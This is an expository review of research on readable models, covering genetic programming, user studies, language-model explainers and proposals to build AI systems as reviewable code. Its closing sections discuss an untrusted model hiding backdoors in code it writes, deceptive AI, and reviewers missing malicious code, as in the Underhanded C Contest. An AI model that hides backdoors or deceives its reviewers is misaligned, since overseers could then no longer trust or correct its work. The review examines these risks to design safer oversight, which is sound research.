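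Adding an input to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Wrapping an expression in a sine lowers it by at least 4.1 points, and by more if the sine is directly inside or around another such function. The quiz therefore supports the objection de Franca's team made to SRBench's node counts, that a short chain of nested functions can be harder to follow than a longer sum.

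The score is only a rough guide, explaining about half of the variation between groups left out of the fitting, with an average error of 26%. It also rises with people's confidence, even when that confidence is misplaced. When half the answers are right, a formula scores 50% if everyone is certain but 17% if everyone chooses 2 on the confidence scale, although people understood it equally well.

Virgolin and colleagues then replaced size with the learned score as the second objective in the NSGA-II search, and ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets. Near the accurate end of the Pareto front, the version with the learned score had significantly lower training error on 12 datasets. On nine, it also had significantly lower error on new data.

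Much of this gain seems to come from longer formulas, because the team compared formulas at the same position on each front rather than at the same size. Their results also allow a rough comparison by size. On the airfoil data, median five-node formulas from the two versions had training errors of 0.565 and 0.566, as a share of the variance. On Boston house prices, the learned score gave an error of 0.283 with five nodes, and minimising size gave 0.281 with four. The learned score assigns a penalty of 2.0 points to these five-node formulas and 7.4 to the four-node ones. At least on these house prices, the learned score produced plainer formulas of about the same size and accuracy.

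The result is useful, but the team never showed the evolved formulas to readers. They judged the formulas more readable based on the score itself and their own inspection.

### Letting users steer the search

A single score ignores differences between readers. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns which formulas one user finds interpretable while genetic programming is running. It shows the user two formulas from the current population and asks them to click on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these clicks to rank formulas, using six features such as size and the number of constants. Genetic programming then uses this ranking as its second objective. A run takes about ten minutes. The finished formula does not include the network.

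Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden tried the method on house prices, credit approval or both. Each student then compared formulas from their own run with about equally accurate ones from runs that had used the 2020 score or size alone, without knowing which was which. The choice of method made little difference for simple formulas. For more complex ones, the students preferred those from their own runs in three of four comparisons, by roughly 10 to 20%. In the fourth, on the credit data, they preferred formulas from the runs that minimised size, by about 7%.

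Personalising the search made the models somewhat less accurate. Halfway along the front for house prices, the mean squared error on new data was about 29, compared with 25 for the 2020 score and 24 for size.

The students' networks also ranked formulas similarly. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference expected between random ones, two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average. The networks differed from the 2020 score by about 0.2 and from rankings by size by about 0.25. A better shared score might therefore provide most of the benefit of a personal one, although a few students disagreed strongly with the rest. The agreement may be inflated because every network was first trained on the 2020 score.

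In 2024, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested the system one component at a time in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*. They wanted the system to work for any program that can be drawn as a tree, so they replaced the features designed for formulas with general ones, such as how often each primitive occurs. Only the last of their three experiments involved human participants.

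In the first experiment, artificial users followed fixed rules, such as "fewer nodes is better" or a sum of random penalties for each primitive. The network learned from up to 150 of their choices. The team compared several ways of encoding a formula for the network. For six inputs and trees with four levels, the simplest encoding used 17 numbers, while the most detailed used 210 to record what is at every position in the tree. The simplest generally worked best, though the difference was not statistically significant. The most detailed could do better on complicated rules but needed far more choices to learn from.

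The 2021 system asked users about the formulas the network was least sure of. Nadizar and colleagues found that this beat asking about random formulas only after 200 to 400 answers. To give 200 answers in a ten-minute run, a user would have to answer one question every three seconds.

The second experiment combined the network with genetic programming, with artificial users answering every five seconds. It covered house prices and the heating needs of buildings. The user's rule affected accuracy, with significant differences in seven of ten comparisons on new data. Readability also had a price. In one run on the heating data, a formula near the accurate end of the front was

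$$x_6-\ln\bigl|x_0-\ln|x_4|\bigr|$$

with an R² of 0.90 on new data. A formula near the readable end of another run was x₆ − x₁ − x₄, with an R² of 0.70. It made no significant difference whether users gave most of their answers early or late.

The team recruited 42 unpaid computer science and engineering students at the University of Trieste for the third experiment. The students used the system on both datasets and then judged four pairs of formulas per dataset. Each pair contained a formula from the student's own run and one of similar accuracy from a search that had used either the 2020 score or formula size. The students did not know which was which, and could call the two equal.

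On average, the students preferred the formulas produced without their help. They had given only about 50 answers per run, half as many as the students in 2021, and the network often mispredicted their choices. But students who gave many answers tended to prefer their own formulas. Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the general features needed more feedback than people were willing to give. This is plausible, but students who answer more questions may also be more interested or better at mathematics. A better test would randomly assign the number of questions each student gets.

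The third experiment doesn't show how human feedback affects accuracy, because the team matched the pairs for accuracy. The evidence on that comes from the artificial users and the 2021 study.

Both studies with students measured preference, which is weaker evidence than the right and wrong answers in the 2020 quiz. A student can click on the shorter formula without being able to use either one. The students in 2021 were also not told what the variables meant, so they could not judge whether a formula made sense. The 2021 system did not simplify its formulas, and one printed example contains the fraction x₁₂/x₁₂, which equals 1. Some students may have rejected formulas because of such clutter.

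### Searching only among small models

In *Less is More*, Virgolin and colleagues argue that research on readable models should focus on small ones from the start. They say genetic programming would still be needed because there are very many possible small formulas. They want new search methods that find useful patterns and pass them on, since the usual operators work badly when a formula has to stay small. Their own system, GP-GOMEA, does this and had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and size in the first edition of SRBench.

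They also draw on their work in hospitals on planning internal radiotherapy for prostate cancer and estimating radiation doses to children's organs. They found that turning users' needs into a good objective for the search took several sessions with those users. The paper describes none of these sessions, so this is more practical advice than evidence, but it suggests that ten minutes of clicking by the students in Trieste was too little.

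Researchers can't use the score from the 2020 quiz to set a size limit, because the quiz formulas had at most about 30 nodes. A 99-node formula that uses only basic arithmetic scores 35%, while six functions nested around a single input score 32% or less, yet few people would find the 99-node formula easier.

### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that a computer can make instead. They distilled neural policies for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games into about 40,000 smaller policies, none of which was evolved. These smaller policies were weighted sums, decision trees, trees whose conditions test weighted sums, and small neural networks.

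They then rewrote the policies in the same format, as Python code that runs one operation after another without loops or matrix operations. They used the time the code takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be quick to use but long to read, because each decision follows only one branch.

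One rewritten policy drives a car that is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. With position p and velocity v, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left: }&0.969p-30.830v+0.575\\ \text{do nothing: }&-0.205p+22.592v-0.63\\ \text{push right: }&-0.763p+8.237v+0.054\end{aligned}$$

At p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a velocity of 0.02 gives scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes the car right. At a velocity of −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes the car left. In both cases the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds momentum.

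The measurements agreed with earlier user studies on two points. People in those studies found decision trees easier to understand than neural networks, and the trees also ran faster. Among models of the same type, people's ratings varied with size, as did running times after the rewriting. Before it, running times barely varied with size. Size in bytes gave a different ranking, in which some networks counted as more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters. On this point, Kohler and colleagues cite computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

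Agreement on these broad comparisons does not show that anybody understands a particular policy. The car's program would run equally fast whether its inputs were called "position" and "velocity" or had meaningless codes, but only the descriptive names let a reader see why it pushes the way it does. The longer names would also add bytes, so the program would count as slightly less readable. The measurements describe the work of calculating an output, so they are at best a proxy for simulatability. They can still help researchers discard policies that are far too long.

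Kohler and colleagues describe a readability score from Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024) that is based on a language model's explanation of a program, but they consider it too slow for large experiments. Unlike running time, such a score could take meaningful names into account. However, a language model may easily explain a program that most people could not follow, so researchers would have to compare its scores with people's answers before relying on them.

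### Language models that explain formulas

Other researchers use language models to help the reader directly. *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (Maddigan, Lensen and Xue, 2024) presents GP4NLDR, a website that evolves formulas to compress many measurements into two or three new ones. A chatbot, built mainly on the now outdated GPT-3.5, receives the formulas and input names and answers questions about the formulas.

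In one example, the search reduced 13 measurements of Italian wines to two numbers. A standard classifier identified the type of wine with 98.3% accuracy from the original measurements and 93.3% from the two numbers. The first number is just the level of flavanoids, a group of plant compounds. The chatbot said the second used proline (an amino acid), colour intensity and alcohol, called all three crucial, and added some general facts about wine.

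A reader can learn more from the formula itself. The website rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1, which makes several of the printed operations redundant. With a for alcohol, c for colour intensity and p for proline, what remains is

$$\frac{a+c+0.595}{1+e^{-\max(0,\,p-c)}}$$

If proline is no higher than colour intensity, the denominator equals 2 and proline has no effect. Proline can raise the result by at most 46%. The result therefore depends mainly on the sum of alcohol and colour intensity, a fact the chatbot did not mention.

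The chatbot also mistakenly reasoned that measurements missing from the formulas were less important in the data, but the search may have left one out because another carries the same information. This mistake matters more in medicine. For a dataset on skin diseases, the researchers asked, "What if I am really old and itchy?" The chatbot replied that age and itching did not appear in the formulas and therefore had less influence on the type of skin disease.

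Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with a second applies to them. Unlike a neural network, though, the evolved formula is short and visible, so a reader can check each claim against it. Maddigan and colleagues did this by hand for their examples. While developing the system, they also saw the language models invent information. The ordinary ChatGPT page expanded the name of GP-MaL, the method behind the website, as "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software". Adding background papers and detailed instructions reduced such errors. The team ran no study with users, and the people who need the chatbot most are the least able to check its answers. EvoSpeak also uses a language model to describe evolved scheduling rules in plain language, and its descriptions need the same checking.

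Sweijen (2024) developed TalkToGP for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Talk to GP*. The system uses a language model only to translate the user's question into one of a fixed set of commands, such as "simplify this formula" or "show the accuracy". Ordinary code then computes the answer. This prevents invented answers, but in tests the system sometimes picked the wrong command or failed to interpret the question.

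Six people with experience in genetic programming each tried to choose the best of 12 formulas twice, once with TalkToGP and once with a simple programming notebook, using different data each time. All six said TalkToGP made the models easier to interpret. One never settled on a formula in the notebook. The other five took about 14 minutes on average with TalkToGP and 7 with the notebook. Sweijen interprets the extra time partly as a sign of deeper analysis, though the participants were also learning a new system.

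The thesis did not test whether participants understood the formulas correctly, and their choices don't clearly show that they did. On bicycle rental data, the two who reached a decision with the notebook chose a formula that simplifies to 2,327 + 2,361(x₁ + x₇). All three who used TalkToGP chose one that simplifies to about 6,737 sin(x₈)/cos(x₁), which most readers would find harder to interpret. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. According to Sweijen, an evaluation of TalkToModel, the system on which TalkToGP is based, did check answers, and participants answered more accurately with it than with a conventional dashboard. However, TalkToModel treated the model as a black box.

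### Do readable models improve decisions?

Even a reader who understands a model may not make better decisions with it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study of 280 people recruited online. Participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could get help from a generalised additive model, which is readable but not evolved. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

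About half of the participants saw plots of how each input affected the model's prediction. The researchers also varied how much control participants had over the predictions. Two groups had to decide before they started whether to use the model. If they used it, one group had to accept its predictions unchanged, and the other could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group could change the predictions freely.

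Seeing the plots did not significantly affect whether people chose the model. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. Being allowed to adjust the predictions had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51.1% to 73.9%.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. These are the average errors, in bicycles:

| Control over the model's predictions | Saw the plots | Did not see them |
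|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Free | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the plots did better in all three groups, but the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would take 1,289 participants. The plots may therefore help a little or not at all. In every group, the average error was higher than the model's, so many participants would have earned more by accepting its predictions unchanged.

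The experiment may understate what readable models can do. Participants saw the plots before they knew that they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone studied them. Bicycle rentals are also easy to predict by intuition, and doctors or engineers who use the same model every day have more reason to learn how it works. But Bohlen and colleagues cite similar findings from experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, readable model than a black box. They also cite studies in which transparency increased trust and acceptance.

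The strong effect of control may matter for evolved formulas, because users can change the formula as well as a single prediction. The port company in Ningbo gave this ability as one reason for preferring evolved formulas. Bohlen and colleagues did not test control over the formula. A user who edits a formula could also make it worse.

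## Proposals to build general AI systems as readable code

The formulas in these reader experiments had at most a few dozen parts. Some AI safety researchers want to build even advanced AI systems as programs that people can read. They worry that a powerful neural network could pass every test and then do harm in a situation nobody tested. Nobody can yet fully explain what a large network computes, so these researchers would prefer code that people can check before running it.

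*Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (Juliano, 2019) is an early proposal for learning systems that produce source code in an ordinary programming language. Juliano expected the first results to be unreadable, with function names like `_EB29F654701535CC`. He called this the labeling problem and thought that solving it fully might take general AI. Language models now routinely choose sensible names and write comments, which removes much of the problem. But the comments can be wrong, as with the chess feature whose description did not match its code.

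Later proposals differ in who writes the code and how, but they all depend on three conditions. The system's abilities have to fit in a program small enough to review, reviewers have to notice harmful behaviour in it, and the program has to do the work itself instead of calling an opaque network.

### Search and design

Alex Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, contrasts two ways of engineering. In search, people specify an objective and a computer tries many candidates until one scores well. Training a neural network is search in this sense. In design, people build something from parts they understand and work out an account of each part as they go. His argument runs roughly like this:

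1. Tests alone can justify trust in a simple artefact. For a complicated one, such as an aircraft, people also need to know how it works.
2. They can know this only if the artefact divides into parts, each with a description that is both simple and accurate, and if little extra machinery connects the parts.
3. Search rewards performance alone, and very few of the artefacts it could return divide up like this.
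4. Writing an accurate description afterwards is much harder than building the artefact and its description together.

Flint concludes that researchers should automate design so that it can use growing computing power, as search does, but he says nobody knows how to automate it.

His example is sorting a list of whole numbers. A network may sort millions of test lists perfectly, but there is no guarantee that it will correctly sort longer lists or larger numbers than those in the tests. A programmer who understands a sorting algorithm can see why it works for every list.

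By this definition, genetic programming is also search. A domain-specific language supplies a description of each primitive, but the combination has no description until the run is over. The tumour pipeline's developers, for example, explained its eight steps afterwards. Flint also thinks Rudin relies too much on models simple enough to understand at a glance. His counterexample is a 3D printer, which people can use if it comes with a good manual. He would measure a model's interpretability by the length of its shortest description in concepts the reader already has. Counting the nodes of a program written in a domain-specific language is similar, since a blur filter counts as one node however much code it runs.

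In the discussion of the essay, one reader argued that if a computer searched for artefacts and descriptions together, the artefacts would work because they were selected for scoring well, not because of their descriptions. Flint agreed, and said that such a search could not tell a faithful description from a merely convincing one. He wants a process that builds both the artefact and its description piece by piece. The same objection applies to language models that write code and comments together, if their training rewards only code that passes tests and comments that people like.

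Another reader objected that the sorting example relies on the assumption that a single error is fatal. The reader argued that people don't hold human workers to that standard, and that it is better to build systems that tolerate errors. Flint conceded that the example was a poor choice, but he still thought that advanced systems must satisfy some conditions at every step, and that checking these conditions requires inspecting the systems' internal workings.

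A more specific challenge to the condition about size used the example of networks that turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra. A program that did this well might need more information about horses and zebras than anyone can hold in mind. A person could understand every small piece of the program without understanding the whole, just as someone can understand each logic gate in a computer without understanding what the computer is doing.

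A further difficulty is that a system can learn things its designers never wrote or checked. In the discussion of a related essay by Flint, a reader gave the example of a fully understood AI system that then reads a book. Flint replied that he wants people to design the architecture and expects the system to use search inside it. His plan would therefore need some other way to check what the system learns, which could be most of what matters in a general system.

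### A program written by an untrusted model

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a short essay from 2023, proposes that a language model write the readable program. The argument starts from mathematical proofs, which people can check without trusting whoever wrote them. A weak chess player, however, cannot tell whether a strong player's suggested move is good. If a language model writes a chess program instead of choosing the move, and people can understand and check that program, they can trust its moves without trusting the language model or judging each move themselves.

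The essay's main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test it on every prompt. If the model instead writes a system of explicit medical rules, reviewers might be able to prove that no input leads to that recommendation. For this check, they might only need to read the program's list of treatments. Ruling out a harmful dose for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses would be much harder.

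The author does not know whether a readable program could do a job such as chief executive. If none could, the author argues, mechanistic interpretability would also fail for a network that did the job, because a full understanding of the network would amount to such a program. This argument applies only to interpretability that aims for a complete account. Researchers with narrower goals, such as detecting when a model internally represents that it is being tested, don't need the whole network to have a readable equivalent. Even if a readable program exists, a language model may be unable to find it, and the author accepts that this is an open empirical question.

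One commenter objected that writing a general AI system as explicit rules probably requires general AI already, and is harder than training a network. The commenter added that intelligence may be too detailed and messy to read. The author answered that the purpose is to get a system people can trust, even if an untrusted general AI has to write it. The untrusted model must at least write the code without hiding a backdoor that reviewers would miss. The author thinks this is easier to achieve than full alignment, because writing software is a limited task that does not need lasting goals.

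Another commenter asked for a hard task on which explicit rules are more robust than a modest neural network. The commenter expected that there were none, because interesting tasks have too many exceptions, and thought that transparency would help people understand failures but not prevent them. The author had no example, but thought that the main problem with older rule-based systems was the work of writing them, and that many language models running together could do a thousand years of that work over a weekend.

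More labour does not settle the question about exceptions. Sentiment classification was one of the commenter's examples, and CLIPPER's rules still got about one text in six wrong on spam and sentiment tasks. The hypertension programs that GPT-4o wrote support the proposal better, because a doctor could object to a specific step. However, they had only about 60 parts and did one narrow job.

### Constructability

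Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon (2024), of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, propose that language models write the code for AI systems through a long series of "pull requests", an approach they call constructability. In ordinary software teams, a pull request is a change that a programmer submits for others to review before it becomes part of the program. Each change would leave a record, so a reviewer could later find out when and why a suspicious behaviour entered the program.

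They would prefer many narrow programs that work together, such as one that washes dishes and one that walks the dog, to a single autonomous agent. They consider a powerful agent dangerous even if its code is transparent.

Proponents' best evidence that plain code can perform at a high level is the chess program Stockfish. Before 2020 it used no neural network, and its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that 780-point gap, the later version would be expected to score about 99% in a match against the earlier one. However, chess has exact rules, and Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020 because the program played better with one.

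Segerie and Gédéon say the proposal depends on whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks, could match systems such as AlphaZero, a network-based program that plays Go, or GPT-2, an early language model. They argue that it might, because the human brain has finite complexity. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about the size of macOS. The estimate counts every minute of the day and night, so it is meant as an upper limit. It also assumes that every concept fits into ten lines, which is disputed for concepts such as "looks like a dog".

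One test of the idea was a program built to distinguish pictures in one category, mostly daisies, from other pictures. It combined small networks for petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, each with at most about a thousand parameters. It was 76% accurate, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the usual way, so it made three times as many mistakes. But the petal detector could be replaced with another, trained separately, without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

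The program was still made of networks, and people had sorted the training pieces by hand because language models did it too unreliably. The team also found that a later layer can adapt to a part that has learned the wrong thing. A "petal detector" might therefore detect something else while the whole program scores well, which would mislead a reviewer who trusted its name. The team's request for money to continue, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, is listed on Manifund as not funded.

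A commenter there offered to contribute but expected the project to fail, and thought it impractical to write versions of the most worrying systems entirely in plain code. This commenter saw more value in replacing one large model with several smaller ones. Gédéon expected that split to cause most of the loss in performance, and hoped that the smaller parts could then become plain code with little further loss. The prototype is too small to show whether this would happen.

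The safety argument also requires all countries with powerful AI to agree to keep it inside laboratories, where the model that writes the code would have to work under strict controls. Segerie and Gédéon assume, as a working hypothesis, that they can ignore deeply hidden deception. They call the safety argument weaker than their argument for feasibility.

### From trained networks to Python

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, comes closest to testing whether learned abilities can become code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, start with a recurrent network, which processes a list one element at a time. At step i it combines the new element x with its hidden state h, a short list of numbers that serves as memory, and computes an output y:

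$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i)$$

The functions f and g are small neural networks. MIPS replaces both with formulas, in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and gives each cluster a label made of bits or whole numbers. If a hidden number only takes values near 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values 1, 2, 4 and 5.
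4. It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce f and g on these labels, and puts them into a Python loop.

The last step is symbolic regression, though MIPS lists candidate formulas systematically instead of evolving them. For adding two binary numbers, the core of the result is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next two bits, b is the bit carried over, and a is the output. `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The code uses the carrying method that children learn for adding decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for checking programs, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly.

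Some results were hard to read even though they were code. The program for adding up the last five numbers had lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190` without the simplification in step 2, but with it the program just stored the last five numbers and summed them.

The team tried MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, on 62 tasks:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo did not |
|---|---|---|
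| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS did not | 11 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw only a ten-element example and had three attempts, while the networks trained on millions of examples. The team had also removed every task that the networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS therefore failed to produce working code for 30 of the 62 tasks the networks had learned, including finding the largest number so far and checking whether parentheses balance. In some cases a little noise put wrong entries in the tables, and in others the network stored information as continuous values that did not form clusters.

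The programs MIPS successfully produced meet all the safety proposals' conditions because they are short, people can check them, and they run without the network. But a programmer could write any of them in minutes. MIPS has not produced code for an ability that people don't know how to program, such as recognising faces.

### Programs from Transformers

Two later projects apply the idea to Transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) train a special Transformer that is easy to convert to code. Its attention can only fetch a value from elsewhere in the sequence, and each part that does calculations usually takes just two numbers. PySR, the genetic programming system that produced the cloud cover equation, then finds a formula for each calculation. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to those of MIPS on the tasks both methods can attempt, and their method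 can also handle continuous values. But developers would have to use this special design instead of an ordinary Transformer.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert ordinary small Transformers into programs in RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. A direct translation is exact under one simplifying assumption, but very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a text, it had 16,201,616 lines. The team then removed everything that hardly affected the output, leaving three lines that compute how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent.

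Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method worked for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a network could handle the longer inputs, and for none of the six on which it could not. They think the networks that failed on longer inputs had learned a collection of shortcuts that can't be written as a short program. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data are so varied, though parts of it might.

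One of the extracted programs sorts whole numbers, the same task Flint used as an example. It repeatedly picks the smallest number larger than the current one and stops when there is none. A reader can see why this should work. But the team counted a conversion as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a reader can't be sure from the program what the network will do. To be sure, people would have to run the program instead of the network.

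### Cheap code and scarce reviewers

When these proposals appeared, writing the code looked like the main obstacle. Segerie and Gédéon estimated that Google's code had taken about 600,000 years of human work, and hoped that language models would one day do that much. In 2026 language models write large programs, so this obstacle is much smaller. It is as uncertain as before whether plain code can do what large networks do, but if it can, somebody has to review the code.

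A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour could read the old Stockfish's 14,000 lines in about two weeks. At the same speed, 100 million lines would take more than 300 working years. A thousand reviewers could finish in a few months, but each would read only a thousandth of the program, and harmful behaviour may depend on parts that different people reviewed.

Someone can also read every line of code and still miss a problem. A commenter on constructability pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent or seems to contain an honest mistake. The commenter argued that guarding against a clever, hostile author therefore means guarding against all bugs.

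None of these proposals cites an experiment that measured how often reviewers find harmful behaviour hidden in a large AI-written program. The nearest evidence comes from the online quiz, whose formulas had at most about 30 nodes and no hidden tricks. The claim that reviewers would notice such behaviour in programs of thousands of lines or more is still unsupported. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by planting faults in AI-written programs of increasing size and counting how many the reviewers catch.

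Segerie and Gédéon propose having language models do much of the reviewing and write extensive tests. They admire the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, 14,000 lines of code would need more than eight million lines of tests. Automatic review makes the volume manageable, but people then have to trust the reviewing model, which is itself an opaque network. Tests are also least useful against a code author who knows what they cover.

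Proofs reduce the need for trust, because a small, well-understood program can check a long proof. Juliano suggested keeping two versions of a program, one readable and one fast, with a machine-checked proof that they do the same thing. This would work for sorting or addition, where people can state exactly what they want, but nobody has an exact definition of harmless medical advice. A proof about the real world is also no better than its model of the world, which is partly why Segerie and Gédéon ask only for transparency.

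Restricting the language is a more practical way to save reviewers' time. The commenter who mentioned the contest suggested rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a fixed limit on most loops and forbid functions that call themselves. A domain-specific language can also leave out dangerous actions altogether, much as Google's scheduling formula could only rank suitable machines. Segerie and Gédéon similarly propose removing skills such as "combat humans" before an agent runs. Reviewers would still have to check what the remaining skills can do in combination, and every skill removed makes the system less general.
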